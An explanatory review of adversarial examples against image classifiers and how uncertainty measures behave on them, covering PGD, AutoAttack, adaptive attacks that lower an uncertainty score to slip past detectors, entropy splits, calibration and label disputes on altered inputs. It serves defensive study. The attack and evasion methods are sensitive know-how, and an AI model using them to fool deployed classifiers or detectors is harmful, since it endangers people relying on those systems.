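# Quantifying uncertainty in the labels that classifiers give to adversarial examples

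## What are adversarial examples, and how is a classifier's uncertainty measured?

A classifier is a system trained to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Most research uses images, and the altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues described the effect in learned classifiers around 2013, and researchers have since produced it in text, sound and physical objects. In *Robust Machine Learning*, a lecture at the Technical University of Munich, Bouniot (2026) reproduces the case of a stop sign with a few black and white patches on it, which vision systems read as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

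A wrong label does less harm if it comes with a warning, and uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that tries to supply such warnings. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may never question a wrong label that a model gives with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts. However, most measures of uncertainty are based on averages over ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for the worst input available.

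### From scores to probabilities

A neural network classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, here 0.67. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, here 0.33. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes this score among the measures it compares.

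Multiplying all three logits by ten doesn't change their order, so the label stays the same, but the confidence rises to 0.99995. The scale of the logits is a by-product of training, and the softmax formula doesn't ensure that labels with a confidence of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time.

### The perturbation ball and how PGD searches it

Any claim about attacks needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the system. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out the usual one for images. Let x be a clean (unaltered) input that the classifier labels correctly. The perturbation ball is the set of all valid inputs within distance ε of x. Any input in the ball that the classifier labels differently from x is an adversarial example.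 This definition assumes that an altered input keeps the correct label of the original, which is called its inherited label.

The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers have settled on ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much robustness reduces ordinary accuracy, takes 98 published models at the ℓ∞ setting and 20 at the ℓ2 setting from RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

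On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 means that each colour value may move up or down by at most 8. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, and each value has up to 17 possible settings. The ball can therefore hold up to 17³⁰⁷² different pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so an attack has to search among them.

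The most common search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label y. Under the ℓ∞ distance the search runs as follows:

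1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back onto the ball: clip any value that has left its allowed range to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat, often 10 to 40 times, and check whether the label has changed.

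In one line,

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

For example, the attack may change a colour value of 120 in the clean picture to anything between 112 and 128. If the search starts at 117 with a step of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection puts it back to 128. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

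PGD follows the local slope, so it might stop at a poor local maximum and miss an input with much higher loss elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated inputs with much higher loss could still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

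Despite the conjecture, some PGD tests were unreliable. Croce and Hein traced some of the failures to the classifier's high confidence. When p_y is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 model with this property by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing the logits changes no label, so the model was exactly as easy to fool as before. PGD had been almost useless on the original model, whose extreme confidence made it look robust, but it measured robustness much more accurately after the rescaling.

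Croce and Hein's remedy includes a loss that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. It is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. If the correct class has the largest logit, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −1/2, and so do logits of 20, 10 and 0. Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress stalls. They ran the improved PGD with both cross-entropy and the new loss, and added two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image.

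The package of four attacks is called AutoAttack, and it has no settings for the user to tune. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported; for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered it as a "minimal test" for new defences. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the leaderboard's current standard tool. All four attacks aim to change the label, so robust accuracy does not show whether the classifier's confidence in a wrong label is high or low.

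### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's structure and all its learned weights, and so can compute the gradients that PGD requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. Keeping the structure and weights secret gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them on the original.

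If a defence surrounds the classifier, an attacker needs to know the defence as well as the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. Suppose a system refuses to answer whenever its uncertainty score u exceeds 0.3. Plain PGD may change the label but leave u at 0.5, so the system refuses to answer. An adaptive attacker subtracts a multiple of u from the loss, so that the same search favours inputs with a wrong label and a low score. Adaptive attacks are therefore the relevant test for any uncertainty measure that is supposed to catch attacks.

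A defence can withstand one adaptive attack and still fail against another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the papers. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since the attack on each defence needs its own loss function and tuning. AutoAttack is convenient because it runs the same attacks on every defence, but it can therefore miss weaknesses that a tailored attack would find.

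### Entropy and its two parts

Confidence uses only the largest probability. Entropy uses all of them:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has the same probability. The maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

A spread-out set of probabilities can have two sources. The input may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have seen too little data of that kind to know better, which is epistemic uncertainty. One set of probabilities cannot tell these apart. The standard method therefore uses several models that all fit the training data. A Bayesian neural network supplies them by keeping a probability distribution over its weights and drawing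 M samples from it; an ensemble consists of M networks that someone has trained separately. Write pₘ for the output of model m and p̄ for the average of all M outputs. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average of the models' entropies and represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights and represents the epistemic part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much uncertainty about the label would fall if one knew the right weights. I is zero if all the sampled models give the same output, because knowing which of them is right would not reduce the uncertainty about the label.

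The arithmetic is easy to follow with two sampled models and two classes, in nats:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |
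| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

In the top row, the models give conflicting predictions. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is epistemic uncertainty. In the second row, the average is the same, but each model assigns equal probability to both classes, so the full 0.693 is aleatoric uncertainty.

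In the row where both models output (0.01, 0.99), both are wrong if the first class is correct. Yet total uncertainty is only 0.056, and the epistemic part is zero because the models agree. An attack that makes every model confidently choose the same wrong class therefore can't be detected from any of the three columns.

Attacks tend to push outputs towards this case even when nobody designs them to. Smith and Gal (2018) explain in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an attack lowers the probability of the correct class or raises that of a chosen wrong one. Since the probabilities add up to one, a strong attack tends to concentrate them, which reduces the entropy. Mutual information, the epistemic part, can't exceed the total entropy, so it must also be low when the total is low. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports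 results for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. Under PGD, AutoAttack and a third white-box attack, CLIP's accuracy and entropy both fell on most of 16 datasets, whereas entropy would need to rise on altered pictures to serve as a warning.

The split has weaknesses even without an attacker. *JUCAL* (2026) highlights the case in the (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01) row, where the uncertainty is partly about how ambiguous the input is, and neither column captures that cleanly. In the last row, the two models choose opposite labels, yet the epistemic part is only 0.020 because neither model is confident. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known defect of mutual information, which stays low when the models' outputs are different but diffuse. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures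 how far models diverge rather than their ignorance. Two models that have learned nothing and output (0.5, 0.5) for every input get an epistemic uncertainty of zero, as do two models with perfect knowledge of a fair coin. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the choice of models and features.

### Measuring whether the uncertainty is any good

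A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should correctly label 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test inputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of inputs in it. Suppose that 100 inputs fall into two bins. The first has 60 inputs with an average confidence of 0.95, and the classifier labels 54 of them (90%) correctly. The second has 40 inputs with an average confidence of 0.70, and the classifier labels 20 of them (50%) correctly. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

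The ECE varies with the choice of bins. It can also be low when the classifier's confidence doesn't help distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. For example, a classifier that reports a confidence of 0.5 for every input and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the classifier, so an attacker who chooses some of the inputs can change it. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on every input and an accuracy of 95%, so that its ECE is zero. If a tenth of the inputs are replaced with adversarial examples that it mislabels at the same confidence, accuracy falls to 85.5% and the ECE rises to 0.095, even though the classifier is unchanged. On the adversarial examples alone, the ECE is 0.95. A calibration figure for a system under attack therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack and the share of inputs attacked.

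The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. An output of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.02 if the first class is correct and 1.62 if it is not, and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 either way. Lower is better, and overstating confidence makes the average score worse. If the first class is correct 70% of the time, reporting (0.7, 0.3) gives an average score of 0.42, and reporting (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.50.

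Often the user only wants to know whether to accept a label. In selective prediction, the system gives a label when its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold and abstains otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5 nats on total uncertainty, a system would abstain on every row of the table above except the one where both models output (0.01, 0.99), and both models may be wrong on that row.

With a stricter threshold, the system answers fewer inputs and, if the uncertainty score is useful, has a lower error rate on those it answers. The risk–coverage curve plots this error rate against the share of inputs answered, called coverage. (Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels, uses the same word for how often the set contains the correct one.) The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number. For example, a system might rank four inputs, one of them mislabeled, from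 least to most uncertain, and answer the first one, then the first two, the first three and all four. If the mislabeled input ranks last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is their average, 0.06. If it ranks first, as an adversarial example does when the classifier mislabels it with high confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52.

AURC gives heavy weight to errors made with high confidence, because it divides them by the small number of inputs answered at that confidence level. A variant, AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers by all inputs instead of by the answered ones. The two orders then give 0.06 and 0.25. AUGRC is the average share of all inputs that are answered with a wrong label. Lower is better for both scores, but both also fall when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, so they can be used to compare uncertainty measures only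 when accuracy is equal.

### Wrong, ambiguous or altered

Researchers on this subject study three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a label is wrong, whether an input is ambiguous, and whether someone has tampered with the input. Any one of these can be true without the other two. If a classifier labels a clean, sharp photograph of a husky "wolf", the label is wrong, but the photograph is neither ambiguous nor tampered with. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous, though the classifier may guess it correctly. A picture that PGD has altered without changing the classifier's correct label has still been tampered with. An adversarial example has been tampered with and has a wrong label, but it is usually not ambiguous to a person.

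Each question needs its own evidence. ECE, the Brier score and AURC compare labels with the truth, so they provide evidence about whether labels are wrong. Researchers can check whether an input is ambiguous by asking several people to label it and seeing whether they disagree. To test how well uncertainty scores detect tampering, researchers mix clean and adversarial inputs and compute the AUROC. This is the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher uncertainty score than a random clean input. If two adversarial examples score 0.4 and 0.1 and two clean inputs score 0.2 and 0.05, the adversarial example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

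Someone deciding whether to act on a label needs to know whether it is correct, and a tampering detector doesn't answer that question. It should flag a failed attack even though the label is correct, and pass the untampered image of a husky even though the label is wrong. Smith and Gal note that if total entropy is used to detect tampering, the digit between 1 and 7 would set off a false alarm because its entropy is high. They preferred mutual information, which should be low for such a digit because the sampled models should agree that it is ambiguous. However, when *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) compared the measures as detectors, the epistemic ones did worse than the total and aleatoric ones, a result the paper describes as surprising. For its PGD attack, it also scored the measures twice, once assuming that adversarial examples have higher uncertainty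 than clean inputs and once assuming that they have lower uncertainty. A detector with a fixed threshold has to use one of these assumptions, chosen in advance, and an adaptive attacker can then search for inputs on the side of the threshold that the detector accepts.

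## What is the correct label of an altered input?

Calibration error, the Brier score and AURC all require a correct label for each input. For a clean photograph, that label comes from the people who assembled the dataset. Nobody labels the altered copies, because every attack on every classifier produces new ones, so researchers reuse the original photograph's label. AutoAttack's robust accuracy and any calibration figure for attacked inputs depend on this reused label. If it is wrong for some altered inputs, a good uncertainty estimate can score poorly on them.

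### The inherited label

Let c(x) be the correct label of an input x, h(x) the label that the classifier gives it, and x′ an altered copy of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The corrupted-instance definition assumes that the altered input x′ keeps the clean input's correct label, c(x). Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that ensures the classifier has mislabeled the altered input. All three definitions coincide if the classifier labels the clean input correctly and the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. However, the error-region definition requires the altered input's correct label, c(x′), which researchers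 usually don't have. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes this problem and uses the corrupted-instance definition.

Sometimes the user wants c(x), however much the input has changed. A stop sign covered with patches is still a stop sign, and a car has to stop whatever the camera image looks like. But if someone redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5, the sensible label is 5.

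In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) object that the convention penalizes classifiers for correct answers. Suppose two inputs lie less than ε apart and have different correct labels. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, and the convention counts that change as a vulnerability. They propose counting an alteration as adversarial only if a reference classifier, which for pictures is human vision, gives x and x′ the same label. Their definition removes the penalty, but applying it exactly would require human labels throughout the perturbation ball.

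### Two overlapping classes

A small example shows how the inherited label and the most probable label can come apart. Suppose that each input is a single number and that two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and inputs of class −1 follow one with mean −1 and variance 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(+1 given x) = e^(−(x−1)²/2) / (e^(−(x−1)²/2) + e^(−(x+1)²/2)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

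The Bayes-optimal label is the class with the higher probability, which here is +1 whenever x is positive. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors on average on clean inputs. In this example the rule is right 84% of the time.

Suppose a clean input at x = 1 has the label +1 and a 0.88 probability of belonging to that class. If an attacker moves it to 0.4, the probability falls to 0.69, and the best label is still +1. If the attacker moves it to −0.2, the probability falls to 0.40 and the best label becomes −1. A classifier that answers −1 with a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated for clean inputs at that position, yet its answer is counted as an error under the convention that an altered input keeps its original label.

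These probabilities describe clean inputs. The probability that an altered input started out as +1 also depends on what the attacker does. Suppose the attacker moves every input by the same distance towards the other class. The two groups then have new centres, and Bayes' rule gives new probabilities:

| Distance moved | New position of x = 1 | P(+1) among clean inputs there | P(original label was +1) under this attack | Accuracy of the Bayes-optimal rule on inherited labels |
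|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 66% |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 42% |

In the bottom row, an altered input at −0.2 is slightly more likely to have started as +1, whereas a clean input at the same position is more likely to be −1. Both probabilities are correct, but a system that doesn't know whether or how its input was altered can't calculate the values in the fourth column.

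The accuracy of 42% is worse than guessing. If only inherited labels matter, it is better to answer +1 for every input, which is right half the time however far the attacker moves them. If the attacker can only move inputs by less than 1, the boundary at zero is still the best choice. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies the classifiers that do best under such attacks, and in its examples their boundaries are often close to the Bayes-optimal one. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) defines a separate optimum for attacked inputs, because the Bayes-optimal classifier may not be robust.

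Suggala and colleagues show that the conflict disappears when clean inputs have zero probability of lying within ε of a point with a different Bayes-optimal label. They prove that, under this condition, training on a combination of clean and adversarial error leads to a Bayes-optimal classifier, even if the adversarial error uses inherited labels. The two overlapping classes don't meet the condition for any ε above zero. For ε = 0.6, 29% of clean inputs are within that distance of the boundary.

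### Label noise in adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it during training. Each example keeps the label of the original input. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that an attack shifts the true class probabilities while the assigned label stays fixed, so some training labels become wrong.

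They measure the shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of classes. For a finite list of classes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

In the example above, moving the input from 1 to 0.4 produces a distance of 0.19, and moving it to −0.2 produces 0.48.

Dong and colleagues first consider an ideal classifier that outputs the true probabilities, and an attacker who takes one gradient step of size ε to lower the probability p_y of the assigned class y. The distance is at least half the fall in p_y. To first order, that fall is ε times the steepness of p_y, and the curvature of p_y limits the error of this approximation. They then bound the steepness from below and obtain

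TV ≥ (ε/2)(1 − p_y)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M

Here L limits how fast p_y can change, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of p_y in the ball. If the clean labels are correct, the expected share of wrong labels after the attack is at least the average distance. For a training set of N examples, the bound on the observed share is therefore, with probability 1 − δ,

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

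where q is the average true probability of the assigned labels on the clean inputs. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.02.

The bound requires the smallest curvature to be above zero. For the two overlapping classes, the curvature is zero at x = 0, so the bound doesn't apply to a ball containing that point, even though the probabilities there can shift by 0.48. The bound also gives no information if q is 1, that is, if every clean input is unambiguous. The paper illustrates the reasoning with an example in which many identical inputs certainly belong to class y, and an attack lowers the probability of y to 0.9. Labels drawn from the new probabilities would differ from y 10% of the time, so keeping y for every input makes about 10% of the labels wrong.

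The experiments concern robust overfitting, a known problem in which the error on attacked test pictures first falls during adversarial training and then rises again. Dong and colleagues suspected that the classifier was memorizing wrong labels. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures once, using an attack on an adversarially trained classifier, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. When the limit on the changes, ε, was large, such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted, whereas a network trained on the clean pictures did not. Random noise as large as 80/255 caused no overfitting, so the damage came from the direction of the changes and not just their size. Overfitting in adversarial training was also weaker with a smaller ε, and with pictures that an ensemble of models had labeled with high probability.

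These results fit the label-noise explanation but don't confirm it directly, because nobody in these experiments measured the true class probabilities of the altered pictures. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained classifier can approximate those probabilities if it has enough data and the probabilities change slowly, but their proof doesn't establish whether it does so on CIFAR-10.

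### Soft labels

If a single class is the wrong training target for an altered input, a set of probabilities, called a soft label, might be better. To make one, Dong and colleagues run an adversarially trained classifier on the altered picture, divide its logits by a temperature T, and mix the resulting probabilities with the inherited label. For CIFAR-10, their method set T to 1.47, which lowers the classifier's confidence, and gave the classifier's output a weight of 0.8. In ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.35% and fell to 41.42% by the end of training. With the soft labels, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%.

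*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) takes its soft labels from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average over training, so it doesn't need a second, previously trained classifier. Each soft label mixes this copy's prediction with the inherited class. To keep the inherited class the most probable, the method gives the prediction less weight when it favors another class. For example, suppose the prediction normally has a weight of 0.8, and it gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.3 to the inherited class "dog". The method subtracts the difference of 0.3 from the weight, leaving 0.5. The target for "dog" is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65, and the target for "cat" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38%, and the final accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%.

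The two methods make different assumptions about the true label probabilities. Dong and colleagues compute a new soft label for each altered picture, whereas Wu and colleagues use one soft label for the whole perturbation ball. In the example with two overlapping classes, the probability of +1 ranges from 0.69 to 0.96 within a distance of 0.6 from x = 1, so no single soft label is correct for the whole ball. At x = −0.2, the inherited class shouldn't even have the highest probability. Both methods improve robust accuracy, but robust accuracy measures agreement with inherited labels. It doesn't measure how close the soft labels are to the true probabilities or to the labels people would give the altered pictures.

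### What people see in altered pictures

People sometimes disagree even about clean pictures. CIFAR-10H is a collection of labels from several people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used it to measure how doubtful the official labels are. If ηₖ is the share of people who choose class k and c is the official label, the label uncertainty of a picture is

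1 − η_c + (the largest ηₖ among the other classes)

The score runs from 0 to 2. If 95% of people say "cat", the official label, and 5% say "dog", the score is 0.10. If they split evenly, it is 1. If 10% say "cat" and 90% say "dog", it is 1.8, and the official label is probably wrong. More than 80% of the test pictures score below 0.1.

Zhang and Evans then looked at the clean pictures that various classifiers mislabeled. For the leading robust models on RobustBench, the average label uncertainty of these pictures was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Random sets of pictures also had lower label uncertainty than the mislabeled ones, and more accurate models tended to mislabel pictures whose labels were more uncertain. Some of the errors counted on this benchmark are therefore disagreements with labels that people also dispute.

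Label uncertainty affects estimates of how robust a classifier could ever be. Zhang and Evans searched for the set of errors that an attacker would find hardest to exploit, given that the classifier mislabels at least 8% of clean pictures. They estimated the highest possible robust accuracy at about 90% when they ignored labels, and at about 82% when they required the errors to have a label uncertainty of at least 0.17, as those of real classifiers do. The best model trained by then had reached 66%. The search is heuristic, so it doesn't prove either limit.

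However, clean pictures with uncertain labels explain few of the errors under attack. Zhang and Evans let a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of pictures with a label uncertainty above 0.7, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The classifier would have gotten most of the skipped pictures wrong, but skipping them removed only about 4% of all errors under attack. A deployed system also wouldn't have the human labels that this rule requires.

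The people who labeled CIFAR-10H saw only clean pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on altered ones. They ran AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255 on their most robust classifier, which mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labeled the altered versions, and the people then labeled the clean ones. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions, and chose the inherited label for about 64% of them.

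Bartoldson and colleagues accepted an inherited label as valid if at least two of the four people chose it, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, and the pictures appeared to show an object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. If people would have labeled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%.

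The evidence is thin, because all three people belonged to the research team and four answers are too few to estimate a distribution of human labels. The result also depends on which classifier is attacked. In the earlier studies that Bartoldson and colleagues review, attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks, which fooled only people who had little time to look. The inherited label is therefore probably a good approximation of what people see when the attack is on an ordinary network at 8/255, but it becomes less reliable as classifiers become more robust.

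### Changes that people notice and classifiers ignore

Most attacks try to change the classifier's label without changing the label people would give. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did the opposite in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An invariance-based adversarial example lies within ε of a clean input, but people give it a different label. The classifier still gives it the clean input's label, which is now wrong.

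The researchers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, chose the result closest to the original, and changed the original towards it as far as a per-pixel limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labeled a mixture of altered and clean digits, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.4, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. At a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

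These limits are common on MNIST but about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. One published classifier came with a proof that it keeps the correct test label on 87% of digits for every change up to 0.4. It matched the inherited label on 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but the human label on only 63%. On the handmade digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it concerns inherited labels. A similar proof that the classifier's confidence stays high throughout the ball would cover digits that people read differently.

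When Tramèr and colleagues used adversarial training to make classifiers robust to larger changes, the classifiers agreed with people less often on the altered digits. When changes limited to 0.4 gave a digit a new human label, an ordinary network agreed with that label 51% of the time, and none of the five robust models did so more than 27% of the time. However, some of the robust models were only claimed to withstand smaller changes or changes of a different kind.

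A smaller ε reduces the problem, but no single value removes it. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that people can't see. Both are at the same ℓ2 distance from the original, but a classifier should respond only to the first change, so distance alone can't determine which label is right. An ideal distance measure would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could then label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

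### Which target should an estimator have?

An uncertainty estimate for an altered input could target the inherited label, the distribution of human labels, or the Bayes-optimal label and its probability. The inherited label requires no new labelling and suits cases like the stop sign, where the user wants to know about the original. However, giving it an accurate probability requires knowing how the attacker behaves. The human distribution suits tasks in which people's judgement defines the truth, but many people must label each altered picture.

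The Bayes-optimal label and its probability come from the distribution of clean data, which may not cover altered inputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input and errors are judged by the altered input's own label. If the data leave gaps, the classifier can match the true labels wherever data occur and still be wrong in the gaps. When an attacked photograph contains a pattern that never occurs in clean ones, the clean data don't determine its class probabilities, although people may still agree on what it shows.

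The choice of label to score against can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose that 40% of people see a horse in an altered picture of a horse, and 60% see a deer. One classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.95, and another gives it 0.40. The first has a Brier score of 0.005 against the original picture's label and the second has 0.72, so the first is better, since lower scores are better. Against the answer of a randomly chosen person, the first averages 1.09 and the second 0.48, so the second is better.

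All three targets lead to the same label if the clean label is right and neither the human majority nor the Bayes-optimal label changes anywhere in the ball. Even then, the probabilities can differ. When the attacker in the two-class example moves the input from 1 to 0.4, the best label is +1 under every target, but a confidence of 0.69 is right for clean inputs at 0.4 and 0.11 too high for the inherited label.

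## Do Bayesian models and ensembles become uncertain when they are fooled?

Around 2017, several research groups proposed that Bayesian neural networks could expose adversarial examples without ever having trained on one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Adversarial examples lie away from the training data.
2. A Bayesian model has high epistemic uncertainty away from its training data.
3. Therefore, high epistemic uncertainty should reveal adversarial examples.

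Nearly all possible combinations of pixel colours look like static. Photographs occupy a thin region among them, which researchers call the data manifold. An attack follows the classifier's gradient, and nothing keeps the resulting image on the manifold. The training data don't determine what a network should output for images off the manifold, so networks that agree on the training pictures may disagree on these. Smith and Gal considered it an advantage that this reasoning assumes nothing about how the attacker works.

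### Do adversarial examples lie away from the data?

Nobody can compute how probable a given photograph is, so the claim is hard to test on real pictures. In a second paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) made a dataset for which they could compute it. They trained a network to compress each MNIST digit into two numbers and to turn any two numbers back into a picture. They then placed a small bump of probability at the position of every 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 pictures from this distribution. When they attacked an ordinary classifier on these pictures, the probability density fell as the pictures became adversarial, even while the digits still looked like the originals.

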